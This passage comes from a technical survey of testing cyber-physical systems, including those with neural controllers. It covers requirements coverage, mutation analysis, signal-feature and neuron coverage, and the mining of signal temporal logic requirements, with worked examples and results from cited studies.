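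Sun and colleagues designed their search around the same idea, generating tests that violate the traffic laws in as many different ways as possible. Apollo violated 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the generated tests caused accidents. In one test, the car had reached the stop line when the light turned yellow, but it hesitated so long that it crossed on red. In another, it had enough room to stop for a yellow light but drove through and caused an accident. Both failures involve the same article of the traffic law but would need different repairs.

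### The aircraft elevator experiment

Bartocci and colleagues' case study is a model of an aircraft's elevator control, with 426 internal state variables and the pilot's command as input. If the command changes sharply and then stays nearly constant for a set time, the elevator must settle close to the commanded position by a deadline. The automaton for this requirement has 241 locations.

| Task | Adaptive testing | Comparison |
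|---|---|---|
| Find a violation | Found after 32 simulations (2 minutes) | Falsification: none after 12,000 simulations (2.5 hours) |
| Visit locations | 110 of 241 after 12,986 simulations | Random testing: 10 of 241 after 12,000 simulations |

These differences are large, but the comparison methods were at a disadvantage. Both chose 40 separate values for the command, one for each sample. Such a random signal almost never stays constant for long, so few of those runs can have triggered the requirement. Most falsification campaigns use only a few control points, and a command that stays constant between them would often trigger the requirement by chance. The experiment shows that the automaton helps a search that has no information about the trigger, but it probably exaggerates how much the automaton would add to a well-designed campaign.

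New locations also became rarer as testing went on. With 1,000 simulations, the method visited 38 to 50 locations, depending on the optimiser's settings. Reaching 110 took about 12,000 more simulations. Bartocci and colleagues suggest using the rate of new locations to decide when to stop testing.

### What an uncovered item means

In the elevator study, 131 locations remained unvisited. An uncovered item may mean that the campaign was too weak, that the system can't produce the behaviour, or that the formula is wrong, and the coverage figure doesn't show which.

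Suppose a campaign on the brakes never visits "Waiting 1". There are at least three possible reasons:

- The simulated driver never pressed the pedal past 10 degrees. The tests then take only transition A, and the remedy is a better campaign.
- The brakes build up enough pressure within the same sample. The tests take A and B, and the brakes are simply better than the formula requires.
- Someone typed 5 instead of 50 in the formula, and the pressure never falls below 6, even when the driver isn't braking. The tests again take A and B, but they say nothing about whether the brakes work.

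Coverage alone can't distinguish the good brakes from the typing error, but an engineer who looked at the pressure while the pedal is up would see the difference at once.

Other checks can narrow the possibilities. A solver can look for any trace that would cover the item, whether or not the model can produce it. If none exists, the formula is at fault. For the red-light clause, this is the same query as the check for inherent vacuity. If such a trace exists, a falsification tool can search for one on the real model, just as it can search for a missing trigger. Whalen and colleagues could prove that 172 obligations were impossible because they had a model checker and a finite model. Bartocci and colleagues stress that their method cannot provide such a proof, and most of the effort in their small examples went into transitions that the system could never take.

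Uncovered items can also show what a system actually does. Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive testing for specification coverage and refinement in CPS models*, added a step that automatically narrows the formula to the part that the system implements. For the good brakes, the result would be

`G( pedal > 10  →  pressure > 50 )`

with no delay allowed. With the typing error, it would have 5 in place of 50, which an engineer might notice more easily in a short formula. But the narrowed formula depends on the search. If the campaign never tried an input that slows the brakes down, the result promises too much.

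Whalen and colleagues also suggest checking whether tests that cover the requirements well cover the model too. If they don't, the model may do things that nobody specified, a requirement may be missing, or the coverage measure may be too weak. Coverage measures offer few other ways to find a missing requirement.

### Neural controllers

That last check requires a model with decisions to cover. The code of a neural network mostly multiplies and adds arrays of numbers, so almost any run executes all of it, and there are almost no decisions for MC/DC to measure. Manjunath (2021), in *Fault-Based Analysis of Cyber Physical Systems*, writes that there is no structured way to ensure that machine-learning components conform to their requirements. Requirements coverage still works because it needs only the formula and the traces.

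Researchers have also measured coverage inside the network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes FalsifyAI, a falsification tool for systems with neural controllers. An outer loop favours inputs that increase a coverage measure for behaviour over time, and an inner loop changes those inputs to lower the robustness. This spreads the search over more of the controller's behaviour. But an input can produce new activity in the network without triggering the formula, so internal coverage can't replace coverage of the requirement.

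Few studies have applied requirements coverage to neural controllers. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures which requirements in a written prompt the tests address, but it studies software that language models write from prompts. The closest recent work on learned controllers is *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, which tracks what remains of the formula after each step of a policy's run. Counting the distinct remainders would give a form of location coverage without extra simulations. In FrozenLake, a policy that avoids the "act" square never reaches the remainder that requires a "reset", so the measure would record the avoidance.

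The levitating magnet shows what UFC coverage could add for a neural controller. Applying the same rules to its STL formula gives two obligations:

- **Response:** at some moment the error is above the threshold, and the magnet recovers in time.
- **Trigger:** at some moment the error is below the threshold, but no full second below the threshold begins within the next two seconds.

Any step in the reference meets the response obligation if it is large enough to trigger the formula and the controller handles it correctly. The trigger obligation is harder to meet because, after a single step, it requires a recovery that takes more than one second. A controller that always recovers in half a second would leave it uncovered.

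A fast controller can still meet the trigger obligation if two steps come close together. Suppose the reference jumps at seconds 10 and 11.2, and the magnet recovers by 10.5 and 11.7. The error is small at second 9.5, but the next full second below the threshold begins only at 11.7, which is 2.2 seconds later. The run satisfies the formula and meets both obligations. It also tests whether the network can handle a second step soon after the first. The stricter competition rules exclude this input because they allow only three constant segments in 40 seconds.

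## Judging tests by mutants and signal shapes

Coverage figures show which parts of a formula the tests exercised, but not whether the tests would expose a fault. *Mutation analysis* measures this directly. An engineer makes copies of the system, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test that exposes the fault *kills* the mutant. Mutation analysis changes the system and keeps the formula fixed, unlike the vacuity checks described earlier, which change the formula.

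*Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018) states the two assumptions behind the method: programmers write nearly correct programs, and tests that detect simple faults also tend to detect complicated ones. The first assumption is doubtful for a neural controller, because nobody writes its weights by hand and a gap in the training data could spoil its behaviour over a whole range of situations.

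Testers can use a mutant to judge a falsification campaign in two ways. They can replay the campaign's inputs on the mutant to see whether those particular runs would have exposed the fault, or run the whole search again on it to see whether the campaign would have found the fault. Rerunning the search is the fairer test when the search adapts to its scores, but it takes more work to set up.

### Three faults in the levitating magnet

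Suppose a campaign on the magnet has two runs, and the original controller passes both. The reference stays at 2 in one run and jumps from 2 to 2.5 in the other. The formula requires the magnet to return to a narrow band around the reference within two seconds and stay there for a second. Here are three mutants:

| Fault | Constant reference | Jump to 2.5 | What would kill the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
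| Position sensor reads 0.2 too low | Violation | Violation | Either existing run |
| Magnet cannot rise above 2.7 | Pass | Pass | A jump to 2.9 |
| Magnet swings one unit past the target after a jump | Pass | Pass | Only a different formula |

With the first fault, the magnet settles about 0.2 too high. The threshold at a reference of 2 is 0.065, so the robustness is about −0.135.

The second mutant survives because neither run sets a high enough target position for the magnet. After a jump to 2.9, the magnet would stop 0.2 short, which exceeds the threshold of 0.092 and violates the formula, so the campaign needs a better test.

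The third mutant survives because the formula doesn't limit overshoot. If the mutant enters and leaves the band at the same moments as the original, the two get the same verdict on every possible input, so adding tests can't kill it. If the overshoot matters, the specification is missing a requirement that limits it.

A mutant can also survive because its fault has no effect, in which case it is called equivalent. For example, if the controller used the absolute value of the position, nothing would change, because the position is never negative.

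To find out why a mutant survived, an engineer can run a falsification search for an input that the original passes and the mutant fails. Such an input is a missing test. If the search finds none, the engineer can compare the traces of the two systems. A large difference in behaviour that never produces a violation suggests a missing requirement, although the search may have missed a violating input.

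### Surviving mutants at a ventilation company

In *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models*, Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues (2026) tried mutation analysis at DUCO, which makes ventilation systems for buildings. The company's tests use assertions (checks built into the simulation model) instead of STL formulas. A test kills a mutant when it triggers an assertion.

| Model | Tests | Mutants killed | Decision coverage |
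|---|---|---|---|
| Summation stage | 5 | 73 of 89 | 100% |
| PID controller | 21 | 133 of 324 | 70% |
| Heating controller | 1 | 44 of 46 | 100% |

In the summation stage, 16 mutants survived even though the tests covered every decision and condition. The PID controller, which is a conventional controller, had 21 tests. The best single test killed 130 mutants, and the whole suite killed only three more. Kavak and colleagues conclude that the suite is largely redundant for finding faults. But assertions that check too little would produce the same pattern, and the researchers don't sort the 209 survivors by cause.

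The engineers had to identify equivalent mutants by hand, and most came from three kinds of change. One replaces element-by-element multiplication with matrix multiplication, which makes no difference when one factor is a single number. The team also tried an automatic method that compares each surviving mutant's outputs with the original's on a large set of generated inputs. If the outputs always agree, the mutant is probably equivalent, but this method took too long on large models.

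That comparison could also help find missing requirements. If the outputs differ but no assertion fires, an engineer can look at the difference and decide whether the system should be allowed to behave that way.

### Counting only violations of the formula

In ordinary mutation analysis, any difference in output can count as a kill. A car that reaches 81 where the original reached 80 would count, although neither comes near its limit of 120. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, propose a stricter rule. A test kills a mutant only if the original satisfies the formula on that test and the mutant violates it. If no possible test can do this, the mutant is "trivially different" and they leave it out. The score is

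`mutants killed  /  mutants that some test could kill`

They applied both rules to the same mutants of two Simulink models. The car's transmission had to keep its speed at or below 120 and its engine speed at or below 4,500 rpm. The aircraft elevator had to settle near the pilot's command within a deadline. They generated one set of tests with adaptive random testing, which spreads inputs evenly over the permitted range, and the other with falsification, running a separate search on each mutant.

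| Model | Tests | Killed, any output difference | Killed, formula violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, 47 mutants | Adaptive random | 47 (100%) | 25 (53%) |
| Transmission, 47 mutants | Falsification | 46 (98%) | 27 (57%) |
| Elevator, 83 mutants | Adaptive random | 74 (89%) | 39 (47%) |
| Elevator, 83 mutants | Falsification | 70 (84%) | 35 (42%) |

The table leaves out 30 equivalent mutants, all of which came from taking the absolute value of a signal that was never negative. A search that knew where each fault was showed that every other mutant violates the formula on some input that the original passes. Four tests were enough to kill all 47 transmission mutants and 12 were enough for the elevator, so the low scores reflect weak tests rather than mutants that could not be killed.

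Surprisingly, falsification did no better than random testing, even though it searches for violations. The scoring rule may be part of the reason, because it doesn't count an input that makes both the mutant and the original violate the formula. Each search looked for an input that made the mutant violate the formula and ignored how the original responded. The original transmission can probably violate it too, since the engine exceeded 4,500 rpm in 97 of 307 runs in the transmission experiment described earlier.

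### Faults that drop out of the score

For specification adequacy, the mutants that the stricter rule leaves out are often the most interesting. Once the magnet campaign includes a jump to 2.9, its tests kill two of the three mutants. The overshooting mutant is trivially different, so the property-based score leaves it out and is two out of two. This score is fair to the tests, since no test could do better, but it doesn't show that the formula permits the overshoot.

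In the 2023 experiments, only the equivalent mutants were trivially different. This is weaker evidence for the formulas than it seems, because a violation of any size counts. Suppose a fault raises a car's top speed by 0.2 and also makes it change gear violently. On an input where the original peaks at 119.9, the mutant peaks at 120.1 and violates the speed limit. The mutant therefore counts as catchable by the speed formula, although no formula covers the gear changes.

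Engineers could therefore report both scores and keep a list of mutants that behave differently but never violate the formula. Recording how each killed mutant violated the formula would also help.

Bloem and colleagues work in the other direction, from a fault to a test that must reveal it. In their example, a camera has to photograph any car on a farm road that races off as soon as its traffic light turns green. Their program builds a test for a camera that never takes pictures:

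1. Keep the farm road empty until its light is red.
2. Send a car and wait for the light to turn green.
3. Move the car away at once.

Any system that meets the specification must now take a picture, so a dead camera causes a violation. The test also avoids vacuity, because it has to produce the trigger to reveal the fault. Without the camera requirement, no such test could exist, because a system with a dead camera could satisfy all the remaining requirements.

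### Signal feature coverage

Mutants are a good way to measure tests, but each mutant needs its own simulations. Running only 21 tests on the 324 mutants of DUCO's PID controller took 3.6 hours. A coverage measure that predicted the mutation results would be much easier to use.

In a block diagram, ordinary coverage is a poor candidate because signals flow through almost every block in every run. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *Signal Feature Coverage and Testing for CPS Dataflow Models*, found that a single random test activated every signal in the transmission model. They therefore measure how varied the signals are, using ten features of each signal:

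- **Basic statistics:** the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and the shape factor, which is the root mean square divided by the mean absolute value.
- **Distribution:** skewness, which measures asymmetry, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are.
- **Peaks:** the largest absolute value, and that value divided by the mean absolute value (impulse factor) or by the root mean square (crest factor).
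- **Frequency:** the highest instantaneous frequency.

Each test gives one value for each feature of each signal. To score a feature, the program divides the feature's range into N equal bins and finds the largest N for which the tests reach at least 95 per cent of the bins. If N is less than 20, the tests must reach every bin.

For example, suppose a car's peak speed can lie anywhere from 0 to 120. Four tests with peaks of 10, 50, 70 and 110 fill four bins of width 30, so the coverage is 4. If the peaks were 10, 20, 25 and 110, they would fill two bins of width 60 but leave some bins empty if the range were split into three or four, so the coverage would be 2. The overall coverage is the average over all signals and features. It has no upper limit, since finer bins are always possible.

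To generate tests, the program first simulates a random suite. Where several tests fall in the same bin, it uses particle swarm optimisation to change some of them, and it keeps the new suite if its coverage is higher. One version covers every feature of every signal. Another concentrates on signals that correlate with the system's outputs and on features that correlate with the formula's robustness.

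### The comparison on five models

Bartocci and colleagues tested both versions on five Simulink models with ten STL formulas and 219 mutants, using the property-based rule for kills. Besides the transmission and the elevator, the models were a fuel controller, the levitating magnet and the steam condenser. The last two have neural controllers and account for 60 of the mutants. The rival methods were:

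- adaptive random testing
- three falsification tools
- two methods that make the system's outputs as diverse as possible
- Simulink Design Verifier, a commercial test generator, with two coverage targets

They repeated each method 30 times. Feature coverage achieved a mutation score about 26 per cent higher, on average, than the best rival. On most models, its best runs killed every mutant after about five hours. The next table shows the mutants that none of the rivals killed.

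| Fault | Mutants | Missed by every rival |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to a signal | 60 | 12 |
| Constant added to a signal | 62 | 11 |
| Signal's sign reversed | 40 | 10 |
| Comparison changed | 10 | 10 |
| Sum replaced by product | 10 | 4 |
| Product replaced by sum | 11 | 3 |
| Plus and minus exchanged | 26 | 7 |
| **Total** | **219** | **57** |

Feature coverage had its clearest success on the ten mutants with changed comparisons, all in the elevator model. It killed all ten, which every rival method missed. In the 2023 study, such mutants had exactly the same robustness as the original model in every random and falsification test, so those tests did not reveal the fault.

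The comparison with falsification is less convincing because the falsification tools had to divide their time equally among the mutants. After 20,000 seconds, each of the 78 elevator mutants would have had about four minutes of search, while feature coverage could spend the whole time on one suite and run it on every mutant.

The scoring problem from the 2023 study also occurs here. The competition results showed that the original controllers already violate one of the magnet formulas and the condenser's formula. For these models, a falsification tool can succeed on the mutant and still get no credit, because the original fails the same test. Bartocci and colleagues say that judging the relative merits of falsification would take further study.

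### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

The 2025 results support a link between feature coverage and mutants killed. The suites with the highest feature coverage killed the most mutants on all five models. Adaptive random testing and Simulink Design Verifier had similar coverage and killed similar numbers of mutants.

But the link between coverage and mutants killed was weaker on closer inspection. The version aimed at the formula covered the relevant features more thoroughly than the general version, yet it killed about the same number of mutants. No single feature consistently predicted kills across the models either. Variety in the signals seems to help, but when two suites both have plenty of it, coverage doesn't reliably predict which will kill more mutants.

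Structural coverage is an even weaker guide. DUCO's summation stage had 16 surviving mutants despite full decision coverage. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing test generators for ordinary software, uses mutants instead of code coverage because higher coverage doesn't always lead to better bug finding. The earlier evidence on requirements coverage is more favourable, since Staats and colleagues linked stricter versions of that coverage to better fault finding.

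None of these comparisons separates the effect of coverage from the effect of suite size. A suite with more tests will usually reach more coverage and find more faults, even if coverage itself doesn't help. To show that coverage helps, an experiment has to compare suites of the same size.

### Coverage inside the neural network

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. The paper showed that neuron coverage distinguishes between sets of inputs better than code coverage does, and that using it as a guide produces more varied inputs. Neither result shows that a test suite with higher neuron coverage finds more faults.

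Later work casts doubt on these coverage measures. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) reports that early experiments found no significant correlation between them and a network's performance or its robustness to adversarial attacks. High coverage may also mean only that the tests share the biases of the training data. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes a study of two learned agents in Mountain Car, a simple driving game, in which high neuron coverage did not go with high reward. That study is closer to control, but an agent's reward doesn't measure how many faults the tests find.

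Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading coverage measure based on how much neuron outputs vary. Adding tests can lower its value. Two tests that give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers proposed updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues also object to treating a test suite's ability to reveal faults as coverage, because a few tests of extreme cases may find many faults and still cover little of the network's behaviour.

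Most of this criticism concerns networks that classify single images, whereas a controller runs its network repeatedly during one simulation. *FalsifAI* (2023), which introduced the coverage-guided tool described in the previous section, therefore defines eight measures that account for time. Some record whether a neuron becomes active at any moment, some whether it stays active for a given duration, and some how its output changes.

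In *FalsifAI*, a poster on the same work, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues report tests on three systems with six formulas and 18 neural controllers. The method clearly outperformed standard falsification tools but did not always beat a version guided by coverage of the *input* space, although the researchers judge the neuron measures the better guide overall. Some of the gain may therefore come from trying more varied inputs, which doesn't require access to the network.

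This is the most direct evidence that neuron coverage helps falsification. The 2025 comparison of feature coverage didn't include FalsifAI, so it doesn't show whether measuring neurons works better than measuring the signals around them. The FalsifAI experiments counted only violations of six given formulas, so a controller fault that those formulas permit could not have counted as a success, however many neurons the tests activated.

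## Inferring requirements from traces and models

The checks described so far need a formula, but engineers often start with only a vague aim. *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) gives examples from the car industry, such as "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle". A search program can't falsify these, because they contain no thresholds or deadlines. *Requirement mining* infers the missing numbers, or sometimes a whole formula, from recorded traces or a model.

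### Formulas with unknown numbers

Parametric STL lets names stand in for the numbers in a formula. An example is

`G[0,τ](speed ≤ π)`

Here π is a *scale parameter*, which stands for a signal value, and τ is a *time parameter*, which stands for the end of a time window. Setting τ = 20 and π = 120 gives the competition's speed-limit formula.

Many values make such a formula true but uninformative. For example, a car that never exceeds 155 mph also never exceeds 500 mph. Jin and colleagues therefore look for *tight* values, which satisfy the formula but would no longer do so after a small change. The engineer specifies the size of that change, δ, as the desired precision.

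Finding tight values is much easier when the formula is *monotone* in its parameters, meaning that moving each parameter in one direction can only make the formula easier to satisfy. For the formula above, those directions are up for π and down for τ. A program can then find the boundary by binary search, halving the range at each step. To locate π between 0 and 200 to within 1, it needs about eight checks instead of 200. The advantage over checking every value grows quickly with more parameters, since a grid of 100 values for each of three parameters has a million points.

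A formula needn't be monotone in its parameters. If it requires an event between s and s + 5 seconds, raising s moves the whole window, which can make the formula true and then false again. No program can decide monotonicity for every formula, but a solver decided it for each of Jin and colleagues' four small examples in about a tenth of a second.

With two parameters, there is usually more than one tight answer. A car that gains 5 mph every second from rest satisfies the formula exactly when π is at least 5τ, so "at most 50 mph for 10 seconds" and "at most 100 mph for 20 seconds" are both tight. Neither implies the other, so the engineer has to choose which parameter gets priority. In Jin and colleagues' model of air-fuel control, giving priority to a small error produced a bound of 0.005 after 1.405 seconds, while giving priority to a short time produced a bound of 0.0075 after 1.244 seconds.

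### The mining loop

Jin and colleagues' program takes a model, a template in parametric STL and at least one trace. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Fit the tightest parameters that all the traces so far satisfy.
2. Run a falsification search on the resulting formula.
3. If the search finds a counterexample, add its trace to the collection and return to step 1.
4. If it finds none, return the formula.

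Suppose an engineer wants to know how quickly the levitating magnet settles after a step in its reference. Time counts from the step, and each recording lasts five seconds. The template is

`G[τ,5](error ≤ ε)`

which means that the error is at or below ε within τ seconds and stays there. The table gives three invented traces, sampled once a second, and a counterexample that the search will find later.

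| Seconds after the step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Trace 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Trace 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Smallest ε for this τ | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Counterexample | 2.00 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Each column gives a tight pair for the first three traces. The engineer wants the shortest deadline for which ε is at most 0.10. A deadline of two seconds would need ε = 0.15, so the program picks τ = 3 and ε = 0.05.

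The program now searches for a violation of G[3,5](error ≤ 0.05). A larger step, from 1 to 3, produces the bottom row of the table. Three seconds after the step the error is 0.09, so the robustness is 0.05 − 0.09 = −0.04. The program adds this trace and fits again. Three seconds is still the shortest possible deadline, but ε rises to 0.09. If the next search finds no violation of G[3,5](error ≤ 0.09), the program returns that formula.

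An ordinary falsification campaign on the first formula would have reported the run in the bottom row as a failure. The mining loop instead loosens the formula until that run passes.

### A mined number depends on the search

Jin and colleagues first tried the loop on a model of a car's automatic transmission. The model broke its intended limits of 120 mph and 4,500 rpm, and mining found that the tight values were 155.5 mph and 4,857 rpm. Every version of the search found these values, because full throttle produces both. The number of simulations rose from 120 to 2,362 as the researchers described the inputs with more parameters and started the search from more points.

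Another template required the car to stay in second gear for at least τ seconds after shifting into it. This time the inferred value of τ depended heavily on the search. The table includes two results from the first version of the work, which Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013) published under the same title.

| Version | Falsification tool | Simulations | Mined minimum time in second gear |
|---|---|---|---|
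| 2013 | S-TaLiRo | 130 | 1.79 s |
| 2013 | Breach | 1,015 | 0.102 s |
| 2015 | Breach, 5 starting points | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 2015 | Breach, 100 starting points | 243 | 0.137 s |
| 2015 | Breach, 1,000 starting points | 1,246 | 0.059 s |

Gears change in whole steps, so the robustness score is flat over large regions and gives the optimiser little guidance. The two tools in the 2013 comparison also had different inputs. Breach could vary the time of the first acceleration and rule out accelerating and braking at the same time, which Jin and colleagues consider a key reason for its better result.

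All five results come from a loop that stopped because falsification found no counterexample. The formula with 1.05 seconds survived this search, yet the car can leave second gear about 18 times sooner. Running the same search again on a mined formula adds little, because the loop returned the formula only after that search found no violation.

Jin and colleagues argue that a formula their tool can't disprove "even after extensive simulations" is likely to be close to the true one. That seems fair for the top speed, but for the time in second gear, an engineer could not have told from the first 2015 result that the search was too short. One precaution is to repeat the mining with a larger budget and check whether the value changes.

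### Faults become part of the formula

Even with a perfect search, mining would describe what the controller does, including anything it does wrong. If badly trained weights caused the slow recovery in the magnet example, the mined formula would still permit it. Failing to falsify a mined formula is therefore no evidence that the controller behaves correctly.

The same limit is familiar in ordinary software testing, where an oracle is the rule that decides whether a test has passed. *TOGA* (2021), a paper on generating oracles with neural networks, points out that oracles inferred from running the current code can't detect bugs already in it and can only show that a later version behaves differently. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of oracles produced with language models, accordingly distinguishes between oracles derived from the implementation and those derived from a specification.

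A common reply is that an engineer reviews the mined values and notices surprising ones. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* treats mined formulas as "de facto" specifications that an engineer then refines into requirements. The best evidence for this comes from Jin and colleagues' largest case study, an experimental diesel engine air-supply controller with more than 4,000 blocks.

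The designers cared about the pressure in the intake manifold after a step in fuel injection. If x is the difference between the pressure and its reference value, the template for settling was

`G[τ,∞)( |x| < π )`

They wanted the shortest τ for which the error stayed within 10 per cent of the signal's amplitude. After four rounds, the mined τ was almost at the end of the simulation, and the error was still above the tolerance. The search had found an input that made the pressure oscillate without settling. The designers confirmed this was a real fault, and the team traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table.

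The repaired model was also simpler. The loop ran on it for 18 rounds and 100,828 simulations, which took about nine hours, and no longer found the oscillation.

Mining succeeded here because it showed that the oscillation would violate any reasonable deadline. Ordinary falsification with a guessed deadline could have found the same oscillation, but an engineer might have blamed the deadline.

But the designers could recognise the value as wrong only because they already knew that the pressure should settle and how much error they would accept. They had a requirement, although nobody had written it as a formula. An engineer without that expectation might have recorded the long settling time as a property of the engine.

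The other results support the reply less strongly. Jin and colleagues also mined a limit on overshoot from the faulty engine model. After 7,000 simulations and 13 hours, the search had found violations of seven candidate limits but none of the eighth, and the researchers don't report being surprised by that limit. They don't say whether the wrong table value affected the overshoot. If it did, the mined limit included its effect.

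The transmission shows another weakness. A time of 0.059 seconds in second gear might well prompt questions, whereas 1.79 seconds looks quite sensible. A poor search therefore tends to return a respectable number, which leaves the reviewer nothing to notice. (The short time came from shifting quickly from first through second to third. Jin and colleagues report that the worse sequences, in which the gearbox shifts into second and straight back, were not possible.)

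Reviewing one number in a template is presumably easier than judging a whole formula, which the capture-the-flag players did badly. The review still works best when the reviewer writes down an acceptable range before seeing the result.

Mined formulas are safer to use for comparing versions of a controller. Jin and colleagues suggest mining a formula from one version and checking other versions against it. An engineer could mine a formula before retraining a neural network, then check the retrained network against it. A violation would show that the behaviour had changed, but the engineer would still have to decide which version was right.

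### Mining conditions on the inputs

Mining can also find the conditions under which a system meets a given requirement. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) presents a method for learning an STL formula that separates the inputs for which the system satisfies its requirement from those for which it doesn't. For the magnet, such a formula might require steps in the reference to be at least three seconds apart.

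An inferred condition is useful if someone can enforce it. An operator can probably space out the steps, but a carmaker can't promise that drivers will press the pedal gently. If the engineer adds the condition as a trigger, the failing inputs no longer satisfy the trigger, so every failure becomes a vacuous pass.

*Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* shows how easily this happens. Its program changes a requirement until every recorded trace satisfies it, on the assumption that engineers have already decided to change the requirement instead of the system. In one example, the engine speed must stay at or below 4,650 rpm, but it exceeds this limit in one trace. One repair raises the limit to 4,800 rpm. Another keeps the limit but suspends it once the throttle has been at 96.3 per cent or more for 2.56 seconds, which on this trace exempts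 exactly the period of the violation.

The researchers tested the method on 12 requirements for six models, including one with a deep neural network, and used 100 traces per model. The most productive of seven variants generated 972 repairs. Of these, 557 held on all the traces, but only 267 remained after the researchers removed those that were trivially true or compared quantities with different units.

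An expert then judged the ten highest-ranked repairs for each model. One original requirement kept the engine speed below 4,750 rpm for the first ten seconds. The repair ranked closest to it dropped the time limit and applied only when the brake torque was at most 10, on a scale from 0 to 325. The expert considered this repair useful. But Jin and colleagues' transmission reached 4,857 rpm at full throttle, so if the two models match, full throttle without braking will violate the repaired requirement. The repair may have fitted the 100 traces only because randomly chosen brake inputs are rarely 10 or below.

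Researchers had inserted faults into two of the six models, so in these cases the requirement was right and the model was wrong. The method still produced plausible requirements that the faulty models satisfied on every recorded trace. With the more favourable ranking, the expert called ten of ten repairs useful for one model and nine of ten for the other, but "useful" meant only that the repair wasn't a tautology and didn't restrict a variable to a single value.

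### Learning the form of a formula

The methods above mostly start from a formula or template that a person supplied. Other methods learn the form of the formula as well as its numerical parameters. They usually need traces labeled, for example, "good" or "bad", and look for a formula that the good traces satisfy and the bad ones violate. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024) does this by searching a prepared database of formulas. *Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025) searches a space in which each formula is a vector, and a neural network translates promising points back into STL. When the network produces an invalid formula, the search gives that point a very low score.

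Labelling traces can keep recorded faults out of the learned requirement. If a person marks the oscillating engine trace as bad, the learned formula has to exclude it. But the formula depends on the labels, and some may be wrong. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) therefore searches for the smallest formula that misclassifies less than a chosen share κ of the traces. With 100 traces and κ = 0.05, the formula may misclassify up to four. If a rare fault appears in only four traces, the formula may misclassify all of them, as if their labels were wrong.

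*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies the idea to learned controllers. It infers formulas that distinguish desirable from undesirable strategies, both obtained by reinforcement learning, but someone still has to decide which strategies are desirable.

A formula that separates good traces from bad ones may still describe good behaviour poorly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, measured the difference between separating classes and describing them. They learned one formula for each class of trajectory in three collections. Their program assigns each trajectory to the class whose formula it comes closest to satisfying while violating all the others. A trajectory can therefore be classified correctly without satisfying the formula for its class.

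| Data | Trajectories | Classes | Classified correctly | Satisfy own formula | Satisfy own formula and no other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships near a harbour | 2,000 | 3 | 96.0% | 87.3% | 79.7% |
| Synthetic paths | 17,500 | 7 | 99.5% | 94.4% | 69.5% |
| Robot arm tasks | 3,620 | 12 | 89.5% | 70.8% | 56.8% |

The percentages are for trajectories that the learner hadn't seen. For one robot task, rotating an object, the program classified 71 per cent correctly, although none of them satisfied the formula. The learned height limit was slightly outside the range of the recordings. Used as a requirement, the formula would reject every correct run.

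The opposite error is harder to notice. The formula for ships that turn back to the open sea is

`G[41,48](y < 38.8)  and  G[41,56](x > 37.1)`

where x and y are the ship's coordinates. It works well as a classifier because only these ships are in that area so late in the voyage. But it places no condition on the first 40 time steps, so a ship could run straight into the island near the harbour and still satisfy it.

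### Learned formulas with statistical guarantees

Several recent methods use conformal prediction to add a guarantee, as the requirement translator described earlier did to decide when to withhold a formula. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the technique into the training of the formulas and reports fewer misclassifications than earlier methods.

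Wang and colleagues use it to return a set of possible classes for each trajectory. They first score how badly each trajectory in a calibration set disagrees with its own class. For a class with n calibration trajectories and an accepted risk α, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where

`k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up`

The robot data have 38 calibration trajectories per class on average. With α = 0.10, the cut-off for a class of that size is the 36th smallest score. A new trajectory's set contains every class for which its score is at or below the cut-off. For each class, the set includes the true class with at least 90 per cent probability, provided that new trajectories of that class resemble the calibration ones.

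Separate cut-offs for each class matter because a single one can hide poor results for a particular class. In one synthetic class, the sets included the true class for only 46 per cent of trajectories with a single cut-off, compared with 87 per cent with separate ones. The lowest figure for any robot task rose from 75 to 87 per cent, while the average set grew from 1.13 classes to 1.25. Both 87 per cent figures are below the 90 per cent target because the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

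As Wang and colleagues point out, the guarantee covers the class label, not whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. It would hold even for the rotation formula that no test trajectory satisfied. It also doesn't cover whether anyone would want the formula as a requirement.

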